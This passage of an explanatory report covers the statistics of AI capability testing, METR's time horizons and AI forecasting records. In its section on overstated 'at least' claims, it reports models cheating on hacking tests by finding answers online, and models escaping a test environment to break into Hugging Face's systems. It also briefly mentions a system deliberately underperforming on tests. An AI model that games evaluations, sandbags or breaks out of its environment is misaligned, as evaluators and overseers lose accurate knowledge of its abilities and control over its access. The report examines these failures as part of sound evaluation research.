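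On some tests, extra tokens add almost nothing. McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, raised the usual limits for six models:

| Test | Usual limit (tokens) | New limit (tokens) | Average gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
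| SWE-Bench Pro (software repair) | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
| HealthBench (medical conversations) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

The gains on the first two tests varied widely between models, and the FrontierMath figure comes from only 12 problems. A flat result like HealthBench's is some evidence of a ceiling, but McFadyen and colleagues warn that this result is specific to their method, and that other tools or ways of using the tokens might raise the score.

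### How a lower bound falls behind

Even a correct lower bound can become less informative as systems improve. *Quantifying Detection Rates for Dangerous Capabilities* (Bova, Di Stefano and Han, 2024) models testers who estimate how dangerous a system is by the most dangerous ability they have detected. The model puts all dangers on one scale, from mild to severe, and gives the tests a detection rate k, which can vary along the scale. If k is constant between a level x and the system's true level y, the chance that the tests detect nothing in that range is e^(−k(y − x)).

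Suppose danger is scored from 0 to 10 and becomes unacceptable at 5. If k is 0.5 throughout, the testers' estimate will typically be about 2 points (1/k) too low. When a system reaches level 10, there is still about an 8% chance (e^(−2.5)) that the tests have found nothing above 5. If the testers run short of hard tests, so that k falls to 0.1 above level 6, that chance rises to about 41%. Their reports that the system is "at least" this dangerous could all be true, even as its actual level rises further above the reported one.

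Spending more on testing shortens the delay in detecting an unacceptable system. If danger rises by one point per period, raising k from 0.5 to 2 across the whole scale cuts the average delay from about 1.5 periods to 0.5. But testers who concentrate only on the most severe dangers can lose track of systems that are becoming more dangerous, so Bova and colleagues recommend dividing the effort between severe dangers and those just above the current estimate.

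These numbers are illustrative. Nobody has measured k for real tests, and a model that is good at hacking and bad at biology has no single place on the scale. The calculation also assumes that systems never pass tests above their true level. If some do, the estimate can be too high as well.

### The statistics of absence

Repeated failures set a statistical upper limit on a system's chance of success. If a system has a chance p of succeeding on each independent attempt, its chance of failing n times in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper limit is the value of p that makes this chance 5%, which is 1 − 0.05^(1/n), or roughly 3/n. Ten failures in a row give a limit of 26%, 100 give 3%, and it takes 299 to get below 1%. Kaur (2026) gives this last figure in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* and credits the underlying result to the statisticians Hanley and Lippman-Hand, who formalized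 it in 1983.

For 20 failures and no successes, the usual formula for error bars gives a range from 0 to 0, which wrongly implies that success is impossible. The correct upper limit is 14%. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, advise against such formulas for tests with fewer than a few hundred questions.

Even a limit of 3% may also leave a large risk if an attacker can try many times. An attacker who made 100 independent attempts, each with a 3% chance of success, would have about a 95% chance of succeeding at least once. If a single success is enough to cause serious harm, testers can't say whether 100 failures in testing are enough without knowing how many attempts an attacker could make.

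Bukkapatnam and Karuturi turned this into a formal test in *When Can We Conclude a Dangerous Capability is Absent?*, a paper for a 2026 machine-learning conference. The tester chooses a threshold success rate in advance, and concludes that the system's rate is below it only if a system at the threshold would be unlikely to succeed so few times. With a threshold of 1%, even zero successes in 100 trials would not justify that conclusion, because a system that succeeds 1% of the time has a 37% chance of failing all 100. Bukkapatnam and Karuturi applied their methods to published data and found that several widely cited evaluations reporting no dangerous capability were too small to support the policy claims based on them.

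In a sequential version of the test, testers weigh the evidence after each trial and stop once it is strong enough either way. This takes up to 40% fewer trials on average when the capability is absent. Testing for many capabilities increases the number of trials needed for each, because every capability tested is another chance to wrongly declare one absent. If testers check ten capabilities and want at most a 5% chance of wrongly declaring any of them absent, the simplest correction allows 0.5% for each. Ruling out a 1% success rate then takes 528 straight failures per capability instead of 299.

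These calculations apply only to the kind of task and elicitation the testers used. If a broken tool makes success impossible, a hundred failures reveal no more about the system's ability than one failure does. *Certifying Capabilities from Finite Tests* (Wu, Sima and Szpankowski, 2026) proves a related limit. Testers can estimate a system's average success rate by drawing tasks at random from a fixed collection, whatever the system is like inside. But they generally can't certify that the system behaves the same way on every task, because the exceptions may all be among the tasks they didn't try. If there were 100 exceptions among a billion tasks, testers would need around ten million random tries to have a good chance of finding one.

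Kaur uses illustrative rates to show why better elicitation can provide more evidence than extra trials. Suppose an attack method gets harmful output from a dangerous model 90% of the time and from a safe one 10% of the time. One failure would favor "safe" by 9 to 1. If ordinary prompts got harmful output once in 1,000 tries from a dangerous model and once in 2,000 from a safer one, it would take about 4,400 failures to provide as much evidence. But if the attack method also worked on 85% of safe models, one failure would favor "safe" by only 1.5 to 1. Testers could estimate the 90% for a real method by trying it on models they already know have the ability.

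### When "at least" claims too much

A success can also mislead, most obviously when the system found the answer instead of working it out. NIST, the US standards agency, describes tests by its AI center in which GPT-5 solved hacking challenges by finding solutions online three times, and o3 did so once. On a test that asks systems to fix old software bugs, some systems could look up newer versions of the code that already included the fixes.

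AISI found in July 2026 that every leading model it examined sometimes tried to cheat on hacking tests. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* reports rates from 7.8% for Claude Mythos Preview to 14.1% for GPT-5.4. These rates count attempts, so they don't measure how far the scores were wrong.

Cheating can reveal an ability. In the same month, OpenAI disclosed that models taking a hacking test had escaped their test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company. According to CSIS's *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, they obtained information that helped them cheat. Their scores on the affected tasks were worthless as evidence of the skills being tested. But the break-in showed that the models could get into a real company's systems, which is a more worrying lower bound than success in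 an exercise.

Scoring can inflate results without any cheating. Someone who guesses on a four-option multiple-choice test will get about a quarter of the answers right. McFadyen and colleagues guarded against luck in part of their analysis by counting a task as within a model's reach only if the model solved it in at least two of five runs. In some runs, they told the models whether each answer was correct and let them try again, up to 999 times. With this feedback, the extra tokens added 15.5 points on Humanity's Last Exam, compared with 8.3 without it. The higher figure is a fair lower bound for someone who can check answers, such as a hacker who can see whether an attack worked, but it may be too high for someone who can't.

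A single genuine success shows that a system can do something, but not that it can do it reliably. If the system succeeds on ten out of ten independent attempts, the 95% lower limit on its success rate is 0.05^(1/10), or 74%. If it succeeds on nine, the limit is 61%, which is missing from a headline that reports only "90%".

Test tasks are also often tidier than real ones. After Claude Mythos Preview completed an exercise on a simulated company network, AISI wrote that it was "at least capable" of attacking small, weakly defended company systems once someone had gained network access. AISI added that its exercises were easier than real targets. AISI's wording is a good model for stating a lower bound because it specifies what kind of target the result covers.

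In biology, how much AI helps can depend heavily on the task. In one study that CSIS describes, people without expertise had 4.7 times the odds of writing a workable plan for producing a virus if they used an AI model rather than only the internet. But when 153 people took part in a laboratory trial with models from mid-2025, AI had no significant effect on whether they completed the steps. The first result is a lower bound only on how much AI can help people write plans. The laboratory result doesn't prove that AI gave no help, and newer models might do better.

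Testers should therefore write "at least" only after checking that the system couldn't look up the answers, that the scoring rewarded what they meant to measure, and that the success wasn't luck. NIST recommends reading the transcripts of test runs for signs of cheating. Claims about real use also need evidence that the real task is no harder than the test.

### What an upper bound would need

Barnett and Thiergart are right that failed tests can't provide an upper bound that holds against every possible form of elicitation. Developers can occasionally get such a bound without tests. *Towards evaluations-based safety cases for AI scheming* (2024) gives the example of GPT-2, an early language model. Anyone who knows its architecture and training data can conclude that it can't process audio. For most abilities nobody has that kind of knowledge, so developers have to argue from failed tests.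 Such an argument can still be good enough for a particular decision.

Redwood Research's *When does capability elicitation bound risk?* divides the argument into four steps. The developer defines the harm, builds a task to stand in for it, elicits the best performance it can on that task, and uses the result to estimate a limit on the harm.

Testers need the substitute task because they can't safely try the real one. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) points out that testers can't see whether an amateur could build a bioweapon with a model's help, but can give the model a multiple-choice exam on how to make a pathogen. If the model fails questions on knowledge an attacker needs, that is some evidence that it couldn't provide enough help. A model that passes may still be useless in a laboratory. The substitute should be a necessary part of the real task and no harder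 than the whole task.

The test must also be hard enough for the system to fail some tasks. If a system completes nearly all of them, testers can't tell where its ability ends. This is why METR could give one system's time horizon only as "at least 16 hours".

Redwood Research's standard for elicitation is that testers should be at least as capable as the people they stand in for. Redwood suggests that 100 full-time contractors could probably outdo all the lone terrorists likely to misuse a model, because there would be more of them and each would be more skilled. But they couldn't outdo everyone who works with openly available models.

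Testers also need evidence that the system tried. *Assuring agent safety evaluations by analysing transcripts* reviewed 6,390 transcripts and found problems that included refusals and faulty use of tools. A model that refuses a request may still be able to do the task. A system might also underperform deliberately, and then even skilled testers with plenty of time could report a limit far below its real ability.

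Because elicitation is never perfect, *Safety Cases* (2024) recommends a large margin between what a model did in tests and what would be dangerous. AISI's results give an idea of how large that margin should be. A developer who considered a model dangerous once it could complete ten-hour hacking tasks would have seen a fivefold margin when testing with 2.5 million tokens, but the same model would have exceeded that threshold with 50 million.

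In practice, testers combine such results with other evidence. METR judged that OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max was a low-risk improvement on earlier models in terms of automating AI research or copying itself without permission. It estimated a time horizon between 75 and 350 minutes, in line with the existing trend. It also relied on there being no changes to the model's architecture, training incentives or access to tools that would have raised the risk. This additional evidence makes the claim stronger than one based on failures alone, but an outsider has to trust what METR knew about how OpenAI built the model.

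An upper bound of this kind holds only until someone finds a better elicitation method. A developer that keeps a model on secure servers can repeat the tests as methods improve, and restrict access if the results get worse. A developer can't take back a model it has released for anyone to download, so the bound would have to hold against every method invented later.

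## Whether published ranges can be trusted: METR's time horizons

METR publishes its time horizons with 95% confidence intervals and the underlying data and code, so outsiders can check how much of the uncertainty the intervals cover. This matters because METR's time-horizon chart has become one of the most quoted pieces of evidence about the speed of AI progress.

### From task results to a time horizon

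METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes a method that starts with tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity that a program can score. The set METR introduced in January 2026 has 228 tasks, which take people between about a second and 30 hours. Skilled professionals do the tasks as quickly as they can, usually with the same instructions and tools as the AI systems, and METR uses the geometric mean of the successful times as the task's length. If two people took one hour and four hours, the length would be two hours. For tasks without usable times, METR uses an expert's estimate. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) reports that this applies to 29% of the tasks.

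Each AI system attempts every task several times, typically six or eight. METR then fits this curve to the system's results:

p = σ(β × (log h − log t))

Here t is the length of a task, p is the predicted chance of success, and σ is the same S-shaped function as in item response theory. METR chooses the h and β that best fit the results. When t equals h, the formula gives 50%, so h is the 50% time horizon. β determines how quickly the chance of success falls as tasks get longer. For Claude Opus 4.6, h was about 12 hours, and a β of 0.6 (with natural logarithms) comes close to METR's curve. With these values, the formula gives an 82% chance of success on one-hour tasks and 40% on 24-hour tasks. The chance is 80% at about 1 hour 10 minutes, so someone who needs that success rate has to choose tasks about a tenth as long as the 50% horizon.

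METR calculates the interval by resampling. Its tasks fall into about 80 families of similar tasks. A program draws that many families at random, putting each back after drawing it, so some appear more than once and others don't appear at all. It draws tasks and attempts in the same way, fits the curve again and records the new time horizon. The program repeats this many times, and the middle 95% of the results form the interval.

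A 12-hour horizon refers to tasks that take people about 12 hours. People often misread it as the time a system works alone, but AI systems usually finish much faster than people. The 50% chance of success is an average across tasks of that length, so the chance on a single task can be much higher or lower. GPT-5, for example, had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. Among tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

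The human times come from people who are new to the project, so METR suggests thinking of them as new employees or freelancers. The horizon also applies only to the kind of work tested. When METR applied the same method to tasks that require using a computer by looking at the screen, horizons were 40 to 100 times shorter.

Marcus objects in *Misplaced panic over AI progress* that 50% is a low standard for work that has to be reliable. METR can't simply report a 99% horizon instead, because it would need around 300 very different tasks in each range of lengths, and almost none could be faulty. If 2% of the tasks were impossible because of mistakes in their design, even a perfect system would never reach 99%.

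### Running out of hard tasks

METR's intervals used to run from about half the estimate to about double it. They became much wider as AI systems began to solve the longest tasks.

| System | Tasks in the set | 50% time horizon | 95% interval | Upper end divided by lower end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 170 | 4h 49m | 1h 49m to 20h 25m | 11 |
| Claude Opus 4.5, measured again | 228 | 5h 20m | 2h 50m to 12h 9m | 4.3 |
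| Claude Opus 4.6 | 228 | about 12h | 5h to 66h | 13 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 228 | "at least 16h" | 8.5h to 55h | 6.5 |

After the first of these results, one of the main researchers at METR wrote that he had no idea whether the true figure was 3.5 or 6.5 hours. METR then more than doubled the number of tasks that take eight hours or longer, from 14 to 31, which narrowed the interval for Opus 4.5 considerably. But Opus 4.6 then solved some of the hardest tasks, so its interval was wide again. Its horizon was twice that of the previous leader, released two months earlier, but Lee (2026) points out in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* that the interval was too wide to tell whether progress had sped up.

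The upper end of the range, 66 hours, is more than twice the length of METR's longest task. Only failures on long tasks pull the curve down, and any given task family is missing from about 37% of the resamples. When the families with those failures are missing, the curve can stay above 50% well past the longest task, so the 66 hours comes mostly from the shape of the curve.

METR reported a time horizon of "at least 16 hours" for Mythos Preview. Only five of the 228 tasks in METR's test were that long, and METR added a notice to its chart that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable. Sixteen hours is the point where METR stopped trusting its test. The statistical lower bound is 8.5 hours, where the interval starts, so the data were compatible with a true horizon of ten hours.

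The interval for Mythos Preview is also proportionally narrower than the one for Opus 4.6, even though METR had less confidence in the Mythos Preview estimate. Resampling draws only on existing tasks, so it can't show how a system would have done on harder tasks that METR hadn't written yet.

Marcus doesn't think Mythos Preview has "broken" the chart, because plenty of tasks remained difficult when the standard was an 80% or 95% success rate. That's a fair point about the test, but METR fits one curve to all of a system's results, so the 80% horizon is not measured separately from the 50% horizon and shares many of its weaknesses.

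### What the interval leaves out

METR changed its set of tasks in January 2026, which allows a small check on the intervals. It listed old and new estimates for seven systems, and six of the new estimates fell inside the old 95% intervals. The exception was a 2023 version of GPT-4, whose estimate dropped from 8.5 minutes to 3.6, just below the old interval's lower end of 4.0. This is a decent result but an easy test, because at least 155 of the original 170 tasks stayed in the set, some with corrections.

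The new tasks also made progress look faster. For systems released since 2023, the estimated time for horizons to double fell from 165 days to 131. METR thinks the added tasks came from a slightly different mix of difficulty. Resampling accounts for chance in drawing tasks of the same kinds, but not for a decision to include other kinds.

In March 2026, METR tried other reasonable choices and reported how they would affect its results. The effects on Opus 4.6, then the leading system, were large:

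| Change to the analysis | 50% time horizon of Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|
| None | 12h |
| Count every attempt at a task under 15 minutes as a success | 9h |
| Use only the tasks that METR has kept private | 7h 11m |
| Correct for errors in the human times | 7h 38m |
| Correct for those errors and use only private tasks | 5h 20m |

The 9-hour figure is strange because the change improves the system's record but shortens its horizon. The curve predicts almost certain success on very short tasks. If a system fails a few of them, the program fits a flatter curve, which reaches 50% at a longer task length. Removing those failures makes the curve steeper and the horizon shorter. Across the alternative curves METR tried, the 50% horizon varied by a factor of about 1.5 and the 80% horizon by a factor of two.

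The difference between private and public tasks came mostly from a handful of public tasks about improving machine-learning programs, at which Opus 4.6 did very well. Anthropic said it hadn't trained on them, but *How to game the METR plot* says that companies train their systems on this general kind of work. It also counted only 14 tasks in the range of lengths that mattered at the time, so one or two more successes could noticeably raise a horizon.

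Errors in the human times are harder to correct. METR estimated that 80% of timed attempts are within a factor of three of a task's true length, and 80% of expert estimates are within a factor of four. METR had timed people on only five of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more. The longest recorded times are probably overestimates on average, because a task is more likely to rank among the longest if its time was overestimated. METR's correction reduced the time horizon of Opus 4.6 by about a third, but METR couldn't rule out a reduction of anywhere from zero to 60%.

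Other corrections would raise the figures. When a professional gives up after six hours, the task probably takes longer than six hours, but METR leaves failed attempts out. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, found that including them raises horizons by 28% to 47%. Allowing for random errors in the human times widened the intervals by only 14%, but a systematic error as large as the typical difference between two people would move every horizon by a factor of 2.3.

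METR concluded that reasonable alternatives generally stay inside its intervals. That is true of the figures for Opus 4.6, but mainly because the interval, 5 to 66 hours, is so wide. Most of METR's alternatives also lowered the estimate, so a reader shouldn't assume that values above 12 hours were as believable as values below it.

Nguyen and Fithian used a more flexible curve than METR's, and for some older systems the new horizons fell outside METR's 95% intervals. Their curve predicted results on unseen tasks better than METR's kind of curve on all 12 measures they used. It also showed that tasks taking people between 2 and 30 minutes are almost equally difficult for AI systems.

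A narrower interval would measure more precisely how well systems do on tasks like METR's, but no statistical correction can make those tasks more realistic. In *Against the METR graph*, Witkin objects that the tasks are contrived and that METR based its human completion times on a small, biased sample of people. METR itself had already listed many of the ways its tasks differ from real work. For example, they don't involve working with other people, and few of them punish mistakes.

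### The same past and different futures

The growth rate is more reliable than any single horizon. In ErnestScribbler's variations, the doubling time changed by less than 10%. If everyone METR timed took twice as long as a typical expert, all horizons would be twice as long, but the doubling time would stay the same. Errors that grow with task length could distort the trend. They could arise if METR overestimated times mainly for long tasks, or gave the harder tasks to more skilled people.

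Even if the past rate is reliable, we can't tell from it whether the rate will last. Jonas Moss reanalyzed METR's data in 2026 and found that several growth curves fit the past about equally well but gave very different forecasts. For example, if a horizon starts at 16 hours and first doubles in four months, each later doubling could take the same time as the one before, 10% less, or 10% more.

| Each doubling takes | Horizon after 8 months | Horizon after 2 years |
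|---|---|---|
| 10% longer than the last | 60h | about 490h |
| The same time | 64h | about 1,020h |
| 10% less time than the last | 69h | about 6,600h |

Intervals like METR's are too wide to distinguish 60 hours from 69. Yet the forecasts for two years out range from about three months of full-time work to more than three years. Under the highest forecast, the horizon would become infinite after 40 months.

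The data exclude some curves. METR tested a straight line and a hyperbola (a curve that rises to infinity at a fixed date) on systems released up to March 2025, and both fit much worse than steady doubling. But many curves lie between the straight line and the hyperbola. One researcher at METR noted that a single assumption about how doubling times will change can move a well-known forecast of automated programming from 2028 to 2050.

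### An order without a scale

Gregory Lewis, another critic of the chart, questions what such a curve measures. He argues that capability may have an order but no true scale. If one system can do everything another can and more, it is more capable, but there may be no fact about how much more capable it is.

The Mohs scale ranks minerals by which ones scratch which, and gives topaz 8, corundum 9 and diamond 10. Both steps are one point, but direct measurements of hardness show that the step from corundum to diamond is far larger than the one from topaz to corundum. A graph of Mohs numbers over time could therefore show steady progress toward harder materials when the real gains were accelerating.

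Human working time can be compared as a ratio, so eight hours is twice four hours. But it measures the length of the tasks rather than the ability of the AI systems, and METR's line is straight only because the chart uses the logarithm of that time. Another measure could rank all the systems in the same order and still show progress slowing down or speeding up.

Nguyen and Fithian's results partly support Lewis. AI systems found it much easier to go from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one than from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases and look the same on the chart. But when Nguyen and Fithian calculated a general ability score for each system from its results across all the tasks, the scores rose almost exactly in line with METR's horizons, so the steady trend doesn't depend on human time alone.

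The ability score, like temperature in Celsius or Fahrenheit, has no natural zero or unit, so it can't show that one system is twice as capable as another. It also assumes that the chance of success follows a particular S-shaped curve. *Human vs Machine Mathematical Difficulty on Project Euler* (2026), which applied METR's method to mathematical programming puzzles, treats that curve as a convenient summary rather than a description of how a model's reasoning fails.

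Lewis's objection mainly weakens claims about how fast capability itself is growing, because those claims assume that equal distances on the chart represent equal amounts of progress. It has little effect on a claim such as "this system succeeds on about half of our 12-hour tasks", which a company can use when deciding what work to give the system.

### Longer tasks and poor judgment

METR published new measurements on November 20, 2026, in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). The new measurements include some tasks that METR estimates would take people far longer than the old ones. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) cites reporting by The Information that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and other recent systems can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that horizons are doubling every 3.6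 months.

That rate means roughly a tenfold increase each year, compared with slightly more than threefold at the seven-month doubling time in METR's original 2025 chart. But 3.6 months is about 110 days, just inside the interval of 107 to 161 days that METR gave in January for systems released since 2023. The new figure alone is therefore weak evidence of a further acceleration.

The systems did worse on the more open-ended work in the update. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked them to design new evaluations for AI, and its staff didn't consider any of the designs useful. The systems were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Training works best when a program can check the answer, so it makes sense that coding and mathematics have advanced faster than choosing what to study.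 A government that wants to know whether AI could take over AI research needs results for both kinds of task, but a horizon of one working week reflects only the tasks a program can check.

### Horizons inside OpenAI and Google

The writer Ramez Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared benchmark horizons with data on how well AI does real tasks inside two companies. At an 80% success rate, he found a horizon of about 9 minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. He adjusted the OpenAI figure upward to account for unclear or impossible requests and faulty tools. The benchmark-based estimates were about six hours for the Google comparison, or 41 times longer, and about nine hours for the OpenAI comparison, or 33 times longer.

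Those longer estimates come from the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many benchmarks, and a rule of thumb that every five points on the index double the 80% horizon, rather than from METR measurements. If the rule is off by five points for the newest systems, the estimate is wrong by a factor of two. According to Naam, METR's own 80% horizon for Mythos Preview, an older system, was about four hours. Comparing that with the company data would give gaps of 27-fold and 15-fold.

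METR's hours and the companies' hours may also reflect people working at different speeds. METR times professionals who are new to a task, and Naam says an expert in the field could be up to ten times faster. He argues that a tenfold difference is too small to explain the gaps he reports. But if the companies' figures reflect the pace of such experts, that difference would explain most of the gaps, leaving them only about three- or fourfold.

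OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) allows a rough check of his claim that real-world progress has been slow. It reports how often OpenAI's agents completed research tasks of different lengths on their own. The last two rows of the table come from fitting the kind of curve METR uses to those success rates, treating the two groups of tasks as 2.8 and 5.7 hours long.

| | March 2026 | October 2026 |
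|---|---|---|
| Success on tasks of 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| Success on tasks of 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |
| Fitted 50% horizon | 51 minutes | 2h 13m |
| Fitted 80% horizon | 13 minutes | 16 minutes |

The 80% horizon is close to Naam's and hardly grew. But the 50% horizon increased 2.6-fold in seven months, doubling about every five months, which is somewhat slower than on METR's tasks. These numbers are crude because each curve has only two points, and the 80% horizon is especially uncertain because it lies far below the task lengths in the data. They still suggest that Naam's conclusion about growth depends heavily on the success rate he chose.

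A company's in-house horizon also depends on the mix of work it gives its agents. OpenAI's agents succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs but only 25% of the time at writing code for the systems that run its models, so a company could lengthen its horizon just by giving its agents more monitoring to do.

Naam is right that a manager shouldn't expect an AI system with a 12-hour horizon to handle a typical 12-hour assignment, and METR says the same. His data show a large difference between measured horizons and performance on typical assignments inside the companies building these systems, but they don't show that METR measured its own tasks wrongly.

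### A range that rests on judgment

METR used a different kind of range in its assessment of Anthropic, published on November 5, 2026. Four of its researchers spent 11 weeks at the company, with access to interviews, training data and the scores of unreleased models. They concluded that by October 2026 Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. They thought the true figure could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times.

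Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) also reports a narrower calculation, in which progress on Anthropic's internal index of benchmark scores since October 2025 was 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). That interval describes uncertainty in the index's trend, while the range of 1.3 to 3 is the researchers' judgment after considering everything else they knew. They considered, for instance, that the index might exaggerate real improvement because it covers tasks that are easy to check, and that progress before October 2025 might have been unusually slow. They also thought the figure could be too low, because automating more research tasks could speed up progress further.

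A judged range can account for problems like these, which resampling would miss. But no formula gives the 1.3 or the 3, and METR has no record of similar ranges to show how often they contain the truth. The range is also only a little wider than the calculated interval. Its upper end is 2.3 times its lower end, compared with 1.9 times for the interval. The alternative analyses of Opus 4.6 changed its time horizon by more than that.

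Lewis's objection also applies here. "Twice as fast" means that scores rose by twice as many points per year. That is twice the progress only if a point in 2026 represents as much progress as a point in 2024.

dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, redrew METR's graph and found that, as well as the two-speed pattern, the scores fit a jump when Anthropic introduced its larger Mythos models, combined with a 1.63-fold increase in speed. That increase is still within METR's range, but under this reading part of the gain would come from a single step that may not happen again.

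The cause of the acceleration is more uncertain than its size. METR's best guess is that about 80% of it came from using AI in research, and it was confident that faster growth in computing power wasn't the explanation. Naam cites an analysis by the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who found that increased spending and other inputs seem to explain much of it. In informal polls, Anthropic's employees had estimated that the latest model made them up to 12 times faster, but METR gave those answers very little weight, partly because speeding up individuals doesn't speed up the whole company by the same amount.

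Outsiders can't settle this, because Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most useful. According to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said the material was proprietary and could have helped competitors speed up their research. Rodriguez notes in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* that METR acknowledged readers would have to rely on its judgment more than it would like. Critics also worry that METR depends on Anthropic's cooperation for access. dprkay could test another trend line because METR was allowed to publish the graph, but nobody outside the two organizations can check the 80% figure that way.

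## Whether forecasters of AI have earned trust in their numbers

Outsiders can check a forecast about a public event more easily than METR's judgment about Anthropic, provided the forecaster gave a number in advance. Some of the best-known predictions did not come with a clear number. Anthropic has predicted extremely capable AI by early 2027, but Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* points out that it is unclear what probability the company attaches to this.

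A useful record also needs many questions. Suppose a forecaster says her ranges each have an 80% chance of containing the true value. It would take about 107 independent questions to show that the actual rate is within ten points of 80%, by the calculation used earlier for rain forecasts. No forecaster of AI has a record nearly that long yet, though a few groups have started one.

### Forecasts for 2025

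Around the end of 2024, the AI Digest project invited people to forecast AI progress over the following year, and 421 did. Epoch AI, a research group, reviewed the results with the AI Digest and the AI Futures Project, the group behind "AI 2027". Most of the forecasters came through the AI Digest's newsletter and its posts on X. About three quarters had some professional or academic experience in AI, usually five years or less. Half expected machines to outperform people at every task by 2030, which made the group as a whole far more bullish than most experts.

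| Question | Value given to forecasters | Median forecast | Outcome | 80% ranges that contained it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research; 1 matches a strong human solution) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 | 87% |
| SWE-Bench Verified (software repair) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% | 87% |
| Cybench (hacking) | 35% | 62% | 82% | 70% |
| OSWorld (using a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% | 86% |
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% | 77% |
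| Combined annualized revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion | 58% |
| Americans who call technology the country's top problem | about 0.4% | 2% | about 0.6% | 73% |

(Epoch AI raised the OSWorld outcome from 66.3% after publication, so the last figure in that row may be out of date.)

About 77% of the 906 ranges contained the outcome, which is close to 80%. But the ranges covered only seven outcomes. If AI revenue had tripled instead of growing almost fivefold, many of the ranges that missed would have been right. A forecaster whose "80%" ranges contain the outcome only 60% of the time would still get at least five out of seven independent questions right in 42% of such surveys.

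The near-perfect median for FrontierMath was partly luck. While people were still submitting forecasts, OpenAI announced a model called o3 that raised the best score from 2% to about 24%. The median forecast was about 30% too low before the announcement and about 10% too high afterward. Combining the two groups gave a median that was almost exactly right.

The largest error was on revenue. The starting figure of $4.7 billion was out of date and should have been about $6.4 billion. But many forecasters expected revenue to double or triple, and even tripling the correct figure would have given only $19.2 billion.

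The survey also asked whether OpenAI would raise its own danger ratings for its models. The median forecasts were 60% for hacking, 65% for acting autonomously, and 30% for helping to make biological and other weapons of mass destruction. OpenAI raised all three. Those forecasts have a Brier score of 0.26, slightly worse than the 0.25 a forecaster would get by answering 50% every time. Many forecasters had doubted that models could give non-experts meaningful help with weapons.

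People who expected human-level machines by 2030 predicted benchmark results about as well as people who expected them later. The second group did slightly better, but the difference could easily have been chance. So the survey gives almost no reason to prefer either group's date.

### Panels of experts and superforecasters

The 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, described earlier for its estimates of extinction risk, also included short-term questions. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* scores forecasts on the first 38 of the tournament's 172 questions to resolve. AI reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025. Superforecasters had given this a 2.3% chance of happening by 2025, and experts had given it 8.6%. Superforecasters had given chances of 9.3%, 7.2% and 20.1% to the scores that language models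 reached on three tests, and experts had given 21.4%, 25% and 43.5%.

Rapid progress in language models helped cause all four of those results, so they were not independent. If they had been, the superforecasters' figures would imply a chance of about 1 in 32,000 that all four would happen. If the results were as closely linked as possible, the chance could be as high as the lowest single figure, 2.3%, or about 1 in 43. The superforecasters clearly underestimated AI progress, but counting these as four separate failures would exaggerate how badly they did.

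The forecasters weren't cautious about all technology, since they overestimated how much carbon dioxide machines would remove from the air in 2024. Experts predicted 0.6 million tons and superforecasters predicted 0.32 million, but the true amount was 0.01 million.

Over all 38 questions, experts and superforecasters were about equally accurate. Individual forecasters did no better than a rule that simply extended the current trend. The median of their forecasts was much more accurate than individual forecasts, but even it didn't clearly beat that rule. Many questions were about rare events or slow-moving quantities, which suit simple rules. Accuracy also had almost no correlation with a person's estimates of long-term risk, so the results don't show whose estimates of extinction risk to trust.

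The Forecasting Research Institute has since started a regular survey, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP). In April and May 2026, the institute asked participants to predict the longest 80% time horizon that METR would report by the end of the year. The longest reported at the time was 1.5 hours. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gives median predictions of 3.4 hours for experts, 3.5 for superforecasters and 3 for the public. Before the survey closed, METR reported 3 hours 6 minutes for Claude Mythos Preview. By May, the public's median for the end of the year was already too low, and the other two medians were less than half an hour above the reported figure.

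LEAP also provided the forecasts about Millennium Prize problems mentioned near the start. In *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025), the median expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve one of these problems, or substantially help to, by 2040. In November 2026, Anthropic's Claude and the mathematician Levent Alpoge proved the Riemann hypothesis, as the blogger Zvi reported in *AI #196*. A proof in 2026 doesn't contradict a forecast of 60% by 2040. But if the experts had thought a solution equally likely in every year, their forecast would imply only about a 7% chance by November 2026.

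### What a survey's median date means

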